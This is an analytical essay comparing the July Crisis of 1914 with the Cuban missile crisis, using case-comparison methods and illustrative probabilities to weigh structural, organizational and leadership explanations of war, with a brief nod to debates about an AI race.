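# July 1914 and October 1962: what the comparison shows about structural explanations of war and about the AI race

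## The two crises and the three kinds of explanation

The July Crisis of 1914 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 were confrontations between great powers that ended in opposite ways. The July Crisis began with the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and his wife in Sarajevo on 28 June, and by 4 August five of Europe's six great powers were at war. The missile crisis began when American photographs showed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. It ended within two weeks, when the Soviet government agreed to remove the missiles. Historians and political scientists compare the two to find out what turns a crisis into a war.

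### July 1914

Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy formed the Triple Alliance. France and Russia were allies, and Britain had an "entente", an understanding short of an alliance, with each of them. Austria-Hungary's most urgent quarrel was with Serbia, a small state that had nearly doubled its territory in the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913. Serbian nationalists also wanted to bring in the Serbs under Austro-Hungarian rule, many of whom lived in Bosnia. On 28 June Gavrilo Princip, a nineteen-year-old Bosnian Serb, shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife Sophie in the Bosnian capital. The head of Serbian military intelligence was behind the plot. The historian Annika Mombauer writes in *July Crisis 1914*, an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, that the Serbian government had not sanctioned it and that Vienna had little evidence of Serbian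 involvement at the time.

In Vienna the decisions lay mostly with the foreign minister, Count Leopold Berchtold. The old emperor, Franz Joseph, would almost certainly accept whatever Berchtold advised, according to Samuel Williamson's *The Way to War* in 1914-1918-online. The day after the murders, the chief of the general staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, demanded mobilization against Serbia, which meant calling up reserves and moving the army to its war positions, mostly by rail. Berchtold first wanted to know what Germany would do. His envoy reached Berlin on 5 July, and Kaiser Wilhelm II promised Germany's full support even if a war with Russia followed. By the next day the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had added his own assurance. Historians call this promise the "blank cheque".

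On 7 July the Austro-Hungarian ministers agreed to send Serbia an ultimatum so harsh that it would have to refuse. Only the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, objected, and his colleagues did not persuade him until 14 July. They then delayed sending the ultimatum because many soldiers were on harvest leave and the French president, Raymond Poincaré, was about to visit St Petersburg, where he and the tsar could have agreed on a reply face to face. Berchtold timed the note to arrive once Poincaré had sailed. Meanwhile the governments in Vienna and Berlin sent their leading men on holiday to avoid suspicion.

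The Austrian envoy delivered the ultimatum in Belgrade at six in the evening on 23 July and gave the Serbian government forty-eight hours to reply. The prime minister, Nikola Pašić, accepted almost all of it, but the envoy had orders to break off relations whatever the answer was. Even Wilhelm now thought the reasons for war had gone. The British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, repeatedly proposed a conference, which Berlin supported half-heartedly and Vienna ignored. On 28 July Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia and began to shell Belgrade.

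Russia regarded itself as the protector of the Slavic peoples. Tsar Nicholas II made the final decisions, and his foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, concluded as soon as he read the ultimatum that war was unavoidable. Russia began preparatory military measures on 26 July. The tsar then agreed to a partial mobilization as a warning to Austria-Hungary, and on 30 July to a general one. Germany demanded that Russia stop, and when Russia refused, declared war on it on 1 August. Germany declared war on France on 3 August because its war plan sent most of the army west first. Bethmann Hollweg had tried to restrain Vienna once he saw that Britain might fight, but he acted late and without the support of his own generals. The British cabinet remained divided until German troops entered neutral Belgium on 4 August. Britain declared war the same day, while Italy remained neutral.

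Historians still dispute how to divide the blame. Mombauer holds that leaders in Vienna and Berlin created the crisis on purpose and that those in St Petersburg, Paris and London reacted to it. Christopher Clark, whose book *The Sleepwalkers* revived the argument in 2012, spreads responsibility much more evenly. The historian Francis Gavin explains in *Crisis Instability and Preemption* that fewer historians now accept the older view that nobody wanted a war and railway timetables forced everybody into one. Mombauer does find a belief in every capital that a great European war was coming sooner or later.

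### October 1962

In April 1961 Cuban exiles backed by the United States landed at the Bay of Pigs to overthrow Fidel Castro's government, but failed within days. President John F. Kennedy then authorized a covert programme with the same aim. A year later the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, thought of putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. The chronology in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Chang and Kornbluh 1998) lists several motives that Soviet sources have since given. The missiles would narrow a large American lead in nuclear striking power and deter another invasion. They would also leave the United States with hostile missiles near its border, as the Soviet Union already had. Castro agreed on 30 May. The plan called for forty launchers under Soviet military control.

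An American U-2 spy plane photographed the sites on 14 October, and Kennedy learned of it at 8:45 a.m. on the 16th. He called in about fourteen advisers, who became the Executive Committee of the National Security Council, or ExComm. They argued in secret for six days. When the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, visited the White House on 18 October and said that Soviet aid to Cuba was purely defensive, Kennedy did not challenge the claim.

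On the first day Kennedy's advisers leaned towards military action. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, recommended an air strike on the missiles and other Cuban bases. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, became the strongest advocate of a naval blockade. He reported that the Chiefs themselves thought a small "surgical" strike impractical, and that an attack would have to cover every military installation on the island and would end in an invasion. Opponents of the blockade answered that it could do nothing about the missiles already in Cuba. The president's brother Robert, the attorney general, asked whether a surprise attack could be morally acceptable. A majority for the blockade formed on 18 October but fell apart that evening. Two groups then wrote out the rival plans in full and criticized each other's papers, and several supporters of the air strike switched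 to the blockade as they did so. On 20 October President Kennedy told his advisers to concentrate on the blockade.

Kennedy announced the blockade on television on 22 October and demanded that the missiles be removed. He called it a "quarantine" because a blockade legally implied a state of war. Khrushchev replied on the 24th that it was an act of aggression, but some Soviet ships turned back. On the evening of 26 October, a long private letter from Khrushchev began to reach Washington. It said that if the United States promised not to invade Cuba, Soviet forces would have no reason to be there. A Soviet intelligence officer had also made a more definite offer to an American journalist at lunch, which was to dismantle the bases under United Nations inspection. The ExComm read the letter together with this offer, though later information from Soviet sources suggests that Moscow had not authorized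 the officer to make it.

The next day, Saturday 27 October, was the worst of the crisis. At nine in the morning Radio Moscow began to broadcast a second message from Khrushchev, which demanded that the United States also remove its missiles from Turkey. In JFK Library's *Black Saturday*, the historian Serhii Plokhy says that Khrushchev had written the first letter in fear of an imminent invasion and decided to ask for more when he woke to find that none had come. An hour or so after the broadcast began, a U-2 on a routine air-sampling flight from Alaska strayed into Soviet airspace through a navigational error. Soviet fighters went up to intercept it, and American fighters, apparently carrying nuclear air-to-air missiles, went up to help it home. Around noon a Soviet missile brought down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. The ExComm assumed that the Kremlin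 had given the order, but Soviet commanders in Cuba had decided on their own.

Kennedy called off the planned reprisal, a decision officers at the Pentagon could hardly believe, but agreed to attack the anti-aircraft sites if they fired on more planes. That night he offered Khrushchev a public guarantee not to invade Cuba if the Soviets removed their missiles, while Robert Kennedy privately told the Soviet ambassador that the American missiles in Turkey would also be removed. Khrushchev accepted on the morning of 28 October. The blockade ended on 20 November, after the Soviet government had also agreed to withdraw its bombers from Cuba.

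Kennedy and Khrushchev made most of the decisions in 1962. *The Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962*, by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, regards it as an unusual feature of the crisis that the White House and the Kremlin conducted it with little input from the bureaucracies that normally take part in foreign policy. That is a fair description of the letters and the bargaining, but it fits the events of 27 October less well. Castro was also making decisions, and neither leader controlled him. On 26 October he ordered his gunners to fire on any American aircraft over the island, and he apparently rebuffed the Soviet ambassador's request to withdraw the order. Kennedy also did not know everything that an invasion force would have faced. Soviet nuclear warheads reached Cuba on 4 October and stayed until 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them, according to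 the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022).

| Stage | 1914 | 1962 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | 28 June: murders in Sarajevo | 14–16 October: photographs of the missile sites reach Kennedy |
| Secret planning | 5–23 July, in Vienna and Berlin | 16–22 October, in Washington |
| Public demand | 23 July: ultimatum to Serbia | 22 October: Kennedy's speech and letter |
| First military move against the opponent | 28 July: war on Serbia | 24 October: blockade in operation |
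| Point of greatest danger | 30 July–1 August: Russian general mobilization, German declaration of war | 27 October: loss of a U-2 over Cuba |
| End | 4 August: British entry into the war | 28 October: Khrushchev's acceptance |

The other powers did not see Austria-Hungary's demands until 23 July, and Britain entered the war twelve days later. The missile crisis also lasted twelve days, from Kennedy's first briefing to the settlement.

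### Three places to look for a cause

A *structural explanation* traces an outcome to the situation the actors share rather than to who the actors are. That situation includes the distribution of power, alliances, technology and the incentives these create. One such account of 1914 starts with Russia's expansion of its army and railways, which led German planners to expect that within a few years they could no longer win a war against Russia and France together. A state in that position has a reason to fight early, whoever governs it. Political scientists call a war begun for this reason a preventive war.

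An *organizational explanation* traces an outcome to the routines, plans and interests of armed forces and ministries. The flight from Alaska is a small, clear example. It was one of the routine air-sampling missions, which had continued as usual, and nobody in the White House had decided to send a spy plane towards the Soviet Union on the tensest day of the crisis.

A *leadership explanation* traces an outcome to the beliefs, skills and choices of particular people. Kennedy's refusal to retaliate for Anderson's death is the obvious example, because the military had a reprisal ready and a different president could have approved it.

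The same fact can fit more than one of these labels. Germany's war plan was the work of an organization, the Prussian general staff, but the staff drew it up because of Germany's situation, with strong neighbours on two sides. The political scientists Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, describe how the levels fit together. In their account, structure sets the incentives and limits what anyone can choose. Domestic politics, in which they include the interests of bureaucracies, then shapes what a state wants and what it can do. The effect of both depends on the perceptions and judgement of a few individuals. On that view, the useful question is how much choice the structure left those individuals.

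### The strong and the weak structural claim

The claim that structure caused the First World War can mean two things. The *strong structural claim* is that given pressures produce the same outcome whoever is in charge, so war would still have followed if other competent people had held the positions of Berchtold, Wilhelm and Sazonov. The *weak structural claim* is that the pressures make war more likely but not certain. If, for illustration, rigid alliances and a tight timetable raised the chance that a crisis ends in war from one in ten to three in ten, the danger would triple, but seven in ten such crises would still end peacefully. A single peaceful crisis under the same pressures would therefore refute the strong claim but be only slight evidence against the weak one.

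The years before 1914 already pose a problem for the strong claim. Levy and Vasquez point out that the alliance blocs, rivalries and aristocratic political culture that are supposed to have produced the war were also present during the crises of 1905, 1908–09, 1911 and 1912–13, none of which led to a general war. They make the same objection to calling the war "over-determined", meaning that several separate sets of causes were each sufficient to cause it. If those causes had been in place for years, they should have caused the war sooner.

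A defender of the strong claim can reply that the pressures had grown by 1914, and the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09 gives this reply some support. Austria-Hungary had annexed Bosnia, Serbia protested with Russia's backing, and troops mobilized, but in March 1909 Russia told the Serbs to give way. Williamson, in 1914-1918-online, gives three reasons why peace held. The Russian army was still weak after its defeat by Japan in 1905, France and Britain offered Russia only token support, and neither Austria-Hungary's foreign minister at the time nor Archduke Franz Ferdinand wanted a war. The first two conditions had changed by July 1914, which broadly fits a structural account. But the third had changed too. When Berchtold's colleagues met on 7 July 1914, that foreign minister had been dead for two years and the archduke for nine days. The earlier crisis therefore partly supports both sides, and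 we cannot tell from it whether Russia's recovery or the archduke's death mattered more.

October 1962 looks like a better test, because the pressures that people blame for 1914 were present again. Both superpowers had allies to protect: the Soviet Union had committed itself to Cuba, and the United States had to consider Turkey and the rest of NATO. Both also had forces ready to fight. The Office of the Historian's *October 27, 1962* records that the Joint Chiefs discussed OPLANs 312 and 316 that day. By then the air plan provided for 1,190 bombing sorties on the first day. Construction of the missile sites also created a deadline. More missiles became operational with each day of talk, and on the morning of the 27th the CIA reported that five of the medium-range sites appeared fully operational.

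If commitments, plans and deadlines of this kind decide the outcome by themselves, the missile crisis should have ended in war. It did not, so either the strong claim is false or the pressures in the two crises were less alike than they look. The same puzzle now comes up in debates about artificial intelligence, which include the strong structural claim that competition forces every company and government to keep racing, whatever its leaders want.

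## What a comparison of two crises can and cannot prove

Setting July 1914 beside October 1962 is a paired comparison, a study of two cases that are alike in some respects but ended differently. The political scientist Sidney Tarrow considers such comparisons very important. *Paired comparisons* (2008), an essay on his methods, describes the procedure as finding cases that are broadly similar but differ in some important or surprising way, then examining each in detail to discover what explains the difference. This is a good way to come up with explanations, but whether it can also prove one depends on the kind of causal claim being made.

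### The method of difference

The reasoning goes back to the *method of difference*, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill described in *A System of Logic* (1843). An investigator compares a case in which something happened with a case in which it did not. If the cases differ in only one circumstance, and that circumstance is present only where the thing happened, it is the cause or an indispensable part of the cause. Mill's example was a man shot through the heart. We know the bullet killed him because he was alive and well a moment before and nothing else had changed.

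This inference holds only if nothing else had changed. If the man had also swallowed poison a moment before the shot, the comparison would fit death by poison just as well as death by shooting. A chemist can prepare two samples that differ in only one respect, but a historian cannot arrange crises that way. Mill himself thought his method could not work in politics, because no two countries would ever match in all respects but one.

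July 1914 and October 1962 are far from such a match. The 1914 crisis drew in most of Europe's great powers, while the 1962 crisis was one that two superpowers could settle between themselves. The leaders of 1962 also had nuclear weapons, and Kennedy knew what had happened in 1914. Each of these differences is a confounder, meaning that it could explain the peaceful outcome by itself. Two cases are also far too few to distinguish between the possible explanations by comparison alone. Five factors that can each be present or absent have 32 possible combinations, and the two crises supply only two of them.

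The sociologist Stanley Lieberson, in *Small N's and big conclusions*, lists the assumptions a researcher must make to infer causes from a handful of cases using Mill's methods. The cause must produce its effect every time, not just make it more likely. There must be no measurement errors, only one cause, and no interaction, which means that one factor's effect may not depend on the presence of another. Lieberson considers these assumptions unrealistic for most social processes, and they clearly fail here.

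Measurement is a problem because researchers must judge whether the pressures of 1962 equalled those of 1914, including whether the Soviet commitment to Cuba was as binding as Russia's to Serbia. The ExComm did not know that nuclear warheads were already on the island, so the pressure its members felt was different from the danger they were in. Interaction between causes is probably a more serious problem. An alliance may be fairly harmless when armies take months to get ready, and a fast mobilization plan may be fairly harmless in a state with no ally to defend. If the two are dangerous only in combination, a researcher who looks for the separate effect of each could conclude that neither matters.

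### Sufficient and necessary causes

The comparison also has a more modest use, which doesn't require the two crises to match in every respect. A condition is *sufficient* for war if war always follows when it is present, and *necessary* if war never happens without it. *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (Goertz and Levy, 2005) shows in detail how this distinction runs through much of the debate on 1914.

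According to the strong structural claim, certain pressures are sufficient to cause war, so one crisis that had the same pressures and ended peacefully is enough to refute it. Other differences between the crises do not matter, because a sufficient cause produces its effect whatever the other conditions are.

A defender of the structural explanation could argue that alliances, war plans and deadlines are enough to cause war only when nobody has nuclear weapons. October 1962 would then not be a counterexample, but the explanation would cover only crises before 1945 and predict nothing about later ones.

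A crisis that ended peacefully cannot test whether a condition is necessary for war. Showing that rigid alliances were not necessary for a great-power war would require an example of such a war without them, and the only war in this comparison had them. The comparison therefore cannot rule out anything present in July 1914 as a necessary condition, including the harvest leave of Austro-Hungarian soldiers.

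Historians argue for necessary conditions in another way. They follow a single crisis from decision to decision and ask what would have happened otherwise. Goertz and Levy point out that calling something necessary already implies such a counterfactual, because it means that without the one event the other would not have occurred. Jack Levy's own chapter in their volume finds a chain of these conditions in 1914:

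- German leaders assumed that Britain would stay neutral at least in the early stages of a continental war. Without that assumption they would not have supported an Austro-Hungarian attack on Serbia.
- Without German support, Austria-Hungary would not have attacked.
- Without Russian intervention, the war would have remained a local one.
- Sazonov believed that a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary would not lead to a general war. Without that belief he would not have pushed for it.
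- Without some form of Russian mobilization, Germany would not have mobilized.

Counterfactuals of this kind are most convincing when they require few other changes. It is easy to imagine Princip's shots missing, but much harder to imagine a Germany with no reason to fear Russia, because so much else in Europe would have to be different.

Breaking any link in a chain of necessary conditions would have prevented the war, but how easy that was depends on how likely each link was once the one before it was in place. In a hypothetical chain of five links, the whole chain has a probability of 0.59 if each link has a probability of 0.9, but only 0.03 if each has a probability of 0.5. Levy thinks the links were likely, and concludes that war was already probable when the archduke died and that leaders had some room to manoeuvre, but not much.

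This position is weaker than the strong structural claim, and so is that of Kenneth Waltz, the best-known structural theorist of international politics. Daniel and Smith (2010), in *Statesmanship and the Problem of Theoretical Generalization*, criticize structural theories for neglecting human choice, but they also quote Waltz's admission that structure is not the direct cause of any particular attack. He thinks special circumstances decide whether one state goes to war with another. Daniel and Smith reply that such a theory would have been little help to anyone in July 1914 or during the missile crisis. That seems right about the choices a leader faces during a crisis, but it is less persuasive about the years beforehand, when governments can still change the alliances and war plans they will bring to the next crisis.

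The historian Paul Schroeder comes closer to the strong claim. In his chapter of Goertz and Levy's volume, he asks what leaders would have had to do to keep the peace in 1914. He answers that doing all of it was almost impossible under the rules by which the great powers then dealt with one another. But he is writing about the Europe of 1914, so he could accept everything that happened in 1962 and say that the rules had changed by then.

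### Why scholars study these two crises

Scholars study the July Crisis because it ended in catastrophe and the missile crisis because it nearly did. A fair sample of crises under similar pressure would also include the ones that diplomats settled and few people remember. Leaving those out makes crises look more dangerous than they are. A researcher who sets out to find one war and one peace will find one of each however rare wars are, so this pair can't show how often such crises end in war.

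A selection effect also makes crises look *safer*, because a nuclear war in 1962 might have left nobody to study it. Suppose, for illustration, that after such a war there would have been only a one in ten chance that anyone would ever write comparative studies of the crisis. If the chance of war had been 90 per cent, peace would still account for 53 per cent of the possible histories in which such studies exist. If it had been 20 per cent, peace would account for 98 per cent. Without the selection effect, the figures would be 10 and 80 per cent. Allowing for the effect would therefore reduce how strongly the peaceful outcome favours the lower estimate of the chance of war, from eight to one to less than two to one.

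Philosophers disagree about how far people should discount the evidence of their own survival, so this correction is open to dispute. Even if it is sound, the strong claim still fails, because if war had been certain, no one would have a peaceful history to look back on.

### One war and one peace in numbers

Leaving the selection effects aside, suppose both crises took place under equal pressures. Let *p* be the chance that a crisis under those pressures ends in war. The values of *p* below are illustrations, not estimates.

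If each crisis had a probability *p* of ending in war, the probability that the earlier one ends in war and the later one in peace is *p* × (1 − *p*). The strong claim sets *p* at 1, which makes this probability 0, so the two outcomes refute it. The probability is 0.09 if *p* is 0.9, 0.25 if *p* is 0.5, and 0.16 if *p* is 0.2. The outcomes are therefore less than three times as likely with a *p* of 0.5 as with a *p* of 0.9, and only about one and a half times as likely as with a *p* of 0.2. These differences are too small to justify much change of mind about the weaker claims.

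More cases would help, and the decade before 1914 supplies them. The historian William Mulligan, in *First World War*, asks why a general European war did not break out much earlier if the international system was so militarised. He counts 44 years of peace between the great powers after 1871. That peace survived four serious crises in the last ten years:

- **1905–06.** Germany challenged France's growing control of Morocco, and Wilhelm II landed at Tangier to make the point. A conference at Algeciras in Spain largely took the French side, and Germany accepted the result.
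- **1908–09.** Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia, and Russia in the end told Serbia to give way.
- **1911.** French troops marched on the Moroccan capital, Fez, and Germany sent a gunboat to the port of Agadir. Germany eventually accepted a French protectorate in exchange for territory in Central Africa.
- **1912–13.** During the First Balkan War, Serbian troops reached the Adriatic coast. Austria-Hungary refused to let Serbia keep a port there, and both Austria-Hungary and Russia strengthened their forces. A conference of ambassadors in London agreed to create an independent Albania, and Serbia had to give up the coast.

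Adding these four crises to July 1914 and October 1962 gives one war in six crises. The probability of these outcomes, in the order they occurred, is *p* × (1 − *p*)⁵. The table also gives the probability of at least one war in five crises, 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵.

| Chance of war in each crisis (*p*) | Probability of one war, then one peace | Probability of the record of six crises | Chance of at least one war in five crises |
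| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.000009 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0156 | 97% |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.0655 | 67% |
| 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.0387 | 23% |

The longer record narrows the plausible range of *p* much more than the pair does. The record is over seven thousand times as likely if *p* is 0.2 as if *p* is 0.9, and about four times as likely as if *p* is 0.5. It still distinguishes poorly between low values, since it is more than half as likely at 0.05 as at 0.2.

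At a *p* of 0.2, each crisis will probably end peacefully, but the last column shows a 67 per cent chance of at least one war in five crises. Somebody in 1904 who knew that *p* was 0.2 and that five crises were coming would have been right to expect a great war, but not in any particular crisis. Pressures can make a war likely over a decade without settling the outcome of any one confrontation.

None of this confirms the weak structural claim that the pressures *raise* the chance of war. The political scientist Jasjeet Sekhon objects in *Quality Meets Quantity* that Mill's methods consider only relationships without exceptions, and says that researchers should compare conditional probabilities instead. Here, those are the chances of war with and without the pressures. All six crises had the pressures, at least on the usual account, so testing whether alliances and tight war plans make crises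 more dangerous would also require a set of crises without them. A war rate of one in six would support the claim if the rate in that other set were one in fifty, but not if it were one in five.

### Where the arithmetic fails

The calculation assumes that *p* was the same in every crisis, but it probably varied. Russia's army, for example, was much stronger in 1914 than in 1909. If *p* was 0.05 in the four earlier crises, 0.8 in July 1914 and 0.2 in 1962, the actual record has a probability of 0.52. With a constant *p*, that probability cannot exceed 0.07.

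This looks like strong support for the view that pressure had been building up, but I chose those numbers to fit the record.

If *p* can be chosen freely for each crisis, setting it at 1 for July 1914 and 0 for all the others gives a perfect fit. A defender of the strong claim who says the pressures had grown by 1914 needs evidence other than the war itself, such as army budgets, railway building or what the general staffs were writing at the time.

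The calculation also assumes that the outcome of one crisis did not affect the next. But a peaceful settlement could make the next crisis worse. Levy's chapter in Goertz and Levy reports that Russian leaders in 1914 remembered their humiliation over Bosnia and feared that another retreat would permanently undermine their influence in the Balkans. Schroeder compares the process to "Galloping Gertie", the American suspension bridge whose oscillations reinforced themselves until it collapsed. The disaster of 1914 probably made the 1962 crisis less dangerous, because Kennedy had it in mind.

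*Selecting cases for comparative sequential analysis* traces this kind of mistake to the method itself. Comparisons in Mill's style tend to treat cases as static units, so they can miss the order and pace of events and the possibility that different paths lead to the same outcome. A checklist of alliances, armies and rivalries would look much the same for 1909 and 1914, and it would leave out Russia's memory of having backed down in 1909.

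### Why 1914 and not before

Despite these faults, the earlier crises make a better control group for July 1914 than the missile crisis does. The crisis of 1912–13 is the closest match. It too began with a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, and it threatened to draw in the same allies. Berchtold, Sazonov, Bethmann Hollweg and Grey were already in office, and the same three emperors reigned in Vienna, Berlin and St Petersburg. Nobody had nuclear weapons, and nobody could have learned from 1914. The explanation for the different outcomes must therefore lie largely in what changed within about a year and a half, and far less changed in that time than in the half century between July 1914 and the missile crisis.

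In *Why 1914 but Not Before?* (2021), Levy and Mulligan compare the July Crisis with the crises that preceded it. They stress what had changed in the Balkans by 1914 and argue that the assassination was more than a pretext.

Serbia came out of the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913 much larger and more confident. According to Levy's chapter in Goertz and Levy, Austro-Hungarian leaders saw their empire decaying while Serbia grew stronger and more hostile. They concluded that they had to break Serbia's hold on the loyalties of the Serbs and Croats under their rule, and that this required a war. They hoped to keep the war local but preferred even a continental war to a negotiated peace that left Serbian influence intact, so a conference like the one in London could no longer satisfy them.

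Germany's advice had also changed. In February 1913 Bethmann Hollweg urged Berchtold not to attack Serbia, but in July 1914 he promised support. If Levy is right that German support was a necessary condition, this difference alone could explain why Austria-Hungary held back in one crisis and attacked in the other. It would not explain why the German leaders changed their minds.

The role of the assassination is harder to settle. On one view, German leaders who feared Russia's growing strength had a reason to fight soon and could have used any incident as a pretext. Levy argued in 2005 that if the archduke had lived, they would have had an incentive to create another pretext while the opportunity lasted. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow disagrees, and Goertz and Levy explain that his case rests on how rare the right sort of crisis was. Lebow finds six ways in which the murders changed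 the political and psychological situation in Vienna and Berlin, and he thinks all six were probably necessary for the decisions that led to war. He also thinks an incident could have set off a war only during a period of about two years, while many others would extend that period from 1912 to 1918.

The length of that period makes a large difference. Suppose each year had a one in four chance of a crisis that could start a general war. The chance of at least one such crisis would be 44 per cent over two years and 82 per cent over six. With the shorter period, Europe might well have avoided a general war if Princip had missed.

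Levy's account of the crisis contains good reasons to think an invented incident would not have worked as well as a real murder. The assassination made military action against Serbia look legitimate. It appalled the tsar, who was willing to see Serbia severely punished as long as it kept its sovereignty. Austro-Hungarian leaders thought a quick attack with firm German backing might keep Russia out. The assassination also removed Franz Ferdinand, who had opposed war in the Bosnian crisis. A staged border clash could have supplied an excuse, but it would hardly have shocked the tsar, and the archduke would still have been alive to argue against war.

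The weight the assassination deserves also depends on the period we compare 1914 with. Goertz and Levy observe that when several conditions are all necessary, people treat the rarest as the most important. If a smoker's house blows up, we blame the gas leak, because he has lit thousands of matches without harm. On an oil rig, where gas is often present, we blame the worker who lit a cigarette. The alliance blocs existed throughout the decade before 1914, so within that decade they resemble the gas on the rig, and the murder resembles the cigarette. Over a century of European politics, two rigid blocs would be rarer than political murders, so we would treat the blocs as more important.

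The earlier crises therefore show only that the alliances were not sufficient to cause war, not that they were unimportant. They also offer no evidence about nuclear weapons, which did not yet exist, so October 1962 is still the more useful case on that subject.

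## Alliances, shifting power and nuclear weapons

The missile crisis counts against the strong structural claim only if the pressures blamed for 1914 were also present in 1962. Alliances look like the clearest example of a shared pressure, because each crisis concerned a small country backed by a great power, Serbia in 1914 and Cuba in 1962.

### How alliances spread the war in 1914

Kenneth Waltz argued that the war spread because the allies needed each other so badly. When several great powers are roughly equal in strength, each depends on its allies to survive. A power cannot restrain a reckless ally by threatening to stay out of a war, because the ally's defeat would cripple it too. On this view, Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary into war or face its enemies alone, and Russia had to follow France because a German victory over France would also have been a defeat for Russia. Christensen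 and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, compare such allies to prisoners chained together, who are all dragged over a cliff if one of them stumbles off it.

France fits the image best. It had no direct interests in the Balkans, but its security against Germany depended on its alliance with Russia. Russia had given France only lukewarm support in the Moroccan crisis of 1911, and French leaders afterwards worried more about losing Russia than about following it into a Balkan war. Poincaré told the Russian ambassador that "if Russia goes to war, France will also."

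Germany fits less well, because its leaders were not being dragged into war. Levy's chapter in Goertz and Levy reports that they doubted Austria-Hungary's resolve, repeatedly urged it to move quickly and did their best to sabotage mediation. Dominic Tierney (2011), in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?*, denies that the outbreak of the First World War was a case of chain-ganging. Christensen and Snyder reply in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914* that they had tried to explain only why the war spread across the continent, not why it began, which is a narrower claim and easier to defend.

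Even so, the number of great powers cannot by itself explain why allies rushed to support one another in 1914. In 1938–39 much the same powers faced Germany again, but each held back, hoping that another would stop Hitler. Christensen and Snyder attribute the difference to what soldiers and politicians believed about attack and defence. Before 1914 they expected quick, decisive offensives, so an ally that did not get help at once might soon be defeated. After the trench warfare of 1914–18 they expected defenders to hold out, and thought they could safely wait. Both beliefs were almost exactly wrong. If Christensen and Snyder are right, the same distribution of power can lead to opposite behaviour, depending on what people believe about warfare.

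Britain's commitments were the loosest, and their vagueness helped to start the war that the firm alliances then spread. Grey would promise neither neutrality to Germany nor help to France. A firm commitment to France and Russia might have deterred Germany, but it might also have encouraged Russia to take more risks. Grey also lacked support at home, where five ministers warned on 27 July that they would resign if the cabinet decided to fight for France. German leaders, at least at first, still expected Britain to stay out. Levy's chapter argues that an informal British warning before the ultimatum of 23 July, or perhaps even as late as the 27th, would have led Germany to restrain Austria-Hungary.

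### Two great powers instead of five

Alliances also helped cause the crisis of 1962. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, the United States stationed missiles in Europe to convince its NATO allies that it could still protect them. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* counts 60 Thor missiles in Britain, 30 Jupiters in Italy and 15 in Turkey, and treats the deployment as one of the causes of the crisis. Kennedy also had to consider that if he attacked Cuba, Soviet troops could cut off or seize West Berlin, an enclave inside East Germany.

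But neither superpower needed its allies the way Germany needed Austria-Hungary. Without Cuba, the Soviet Union would have lost a friendly government and some missile sites, but it would have kept the army and most of the weapons on which its safety depended. The two leaders could therefore settle without their allies' consent. Khrushchev accepted Kennedy's terms without consulting Castro, and Kennedy promised to remove the missiles in Turkey without asking the Turkish government. In July 1914 a settlement needed Austria-Hungary's consent, and its leaders did not want to settle.

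Waltz also argues that two great powers are less likely to miscalculate than several are. The five that went to war in 1914 made up ten pairs, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union made up only one. Each government in 1914 had to guess how the others would respond to a quarrel that might not directly concern them. Germany's most damaging mistake that July was misjudging what a third power, Britain, would do. The French and Russian governments, and even Grey himself, were unsure what Britain would do. In 1962 no third country was strong enough for its choice to decide the outcome.

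Two powers can still misjudge each other. Khrushchev was wrong about how Kennedy would react to the missiles, and American intelligence missed the warheads. Waltz himself thinks that superpowers tend to overreact to threats in distant places, because each knows that no one else can resist its rival there. Christensen and Snyder answer that such places matter little to the balance between two superpowers, and they attribute Cold War overreactions to domestic politics and mistaken ideas. Either way, having only two great powers made the missile crisis easier to settle but did not guarantee a settlement.

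### Germany's fear of Russian growth

Russia's growing strength gave German leaders a motive for preventive war. Russia planned to enlarge its army by 40 per cent over four years, and the Germans expected it to finish this and the modernization of its railways by 1917. Levy (in Goertz and Levy) calls this incentive to fight early probably the single most important reason why a general war came in 1914 and not in an earlier crisis.

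A state that expects to grow weaker gains by attacking now only if a later war is likely enough. Suppose a government values victory at 100, defeat at 0 and lasting peace at 70, and that any war subtracts 20 from the value of its outcome. Its chance of winning is 60 per cent now but will be 40 per cent in three years. War now is worth 40, and war later only 20. If *r* is the chance that war will come later anyway, waiting is worth 20*r* + 70(1 − *r*), so attacking now is better only if *r* is above 0.6. To justify attacking, German leaders who reasoned this way needed to believe both that Russia was overtaking them and that a war with it was probably coming.

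*New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) shows that historians and political scientists still disagree about how much of the war this motive explains. Marc Trachtenberg accepts that Germany fought a preventive war but argues that French and Russian leaders reasoned similarly. Dale Copeland replies that France and Russia mobilized only because they thought war was days away, while German leaders preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia. Stephen Schuker agrees that only Germany's rulers looked for an excuse to strike first, but considers their fear poorly founded because they had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. In terms of the example, they had little evidence that *r* was high. Robert Jervis, who introduces the debate, does not find their fear unreasonable.

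Some evidence for a preventive motive comes from Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff. In May 1914 he complained to Conrad that "our people" were still waiting for a British declaration of neutrality that would never come. Levy's chapter presents this as Moltke's explanation of why Germany had not already started a preventive war. The remark suggests that Moltke was ready for one but the civilians were holding back. Further evidence comes from the diaries of Kurt Riezler, an aide to Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg. According to Lebow's chapter in the same volume, their publication has led most German historians to agree that the chancellor did not set out to provoke a European war. He was willing to risk one because he believed that it would come sooner or later and that Germany's chances fell with every year.

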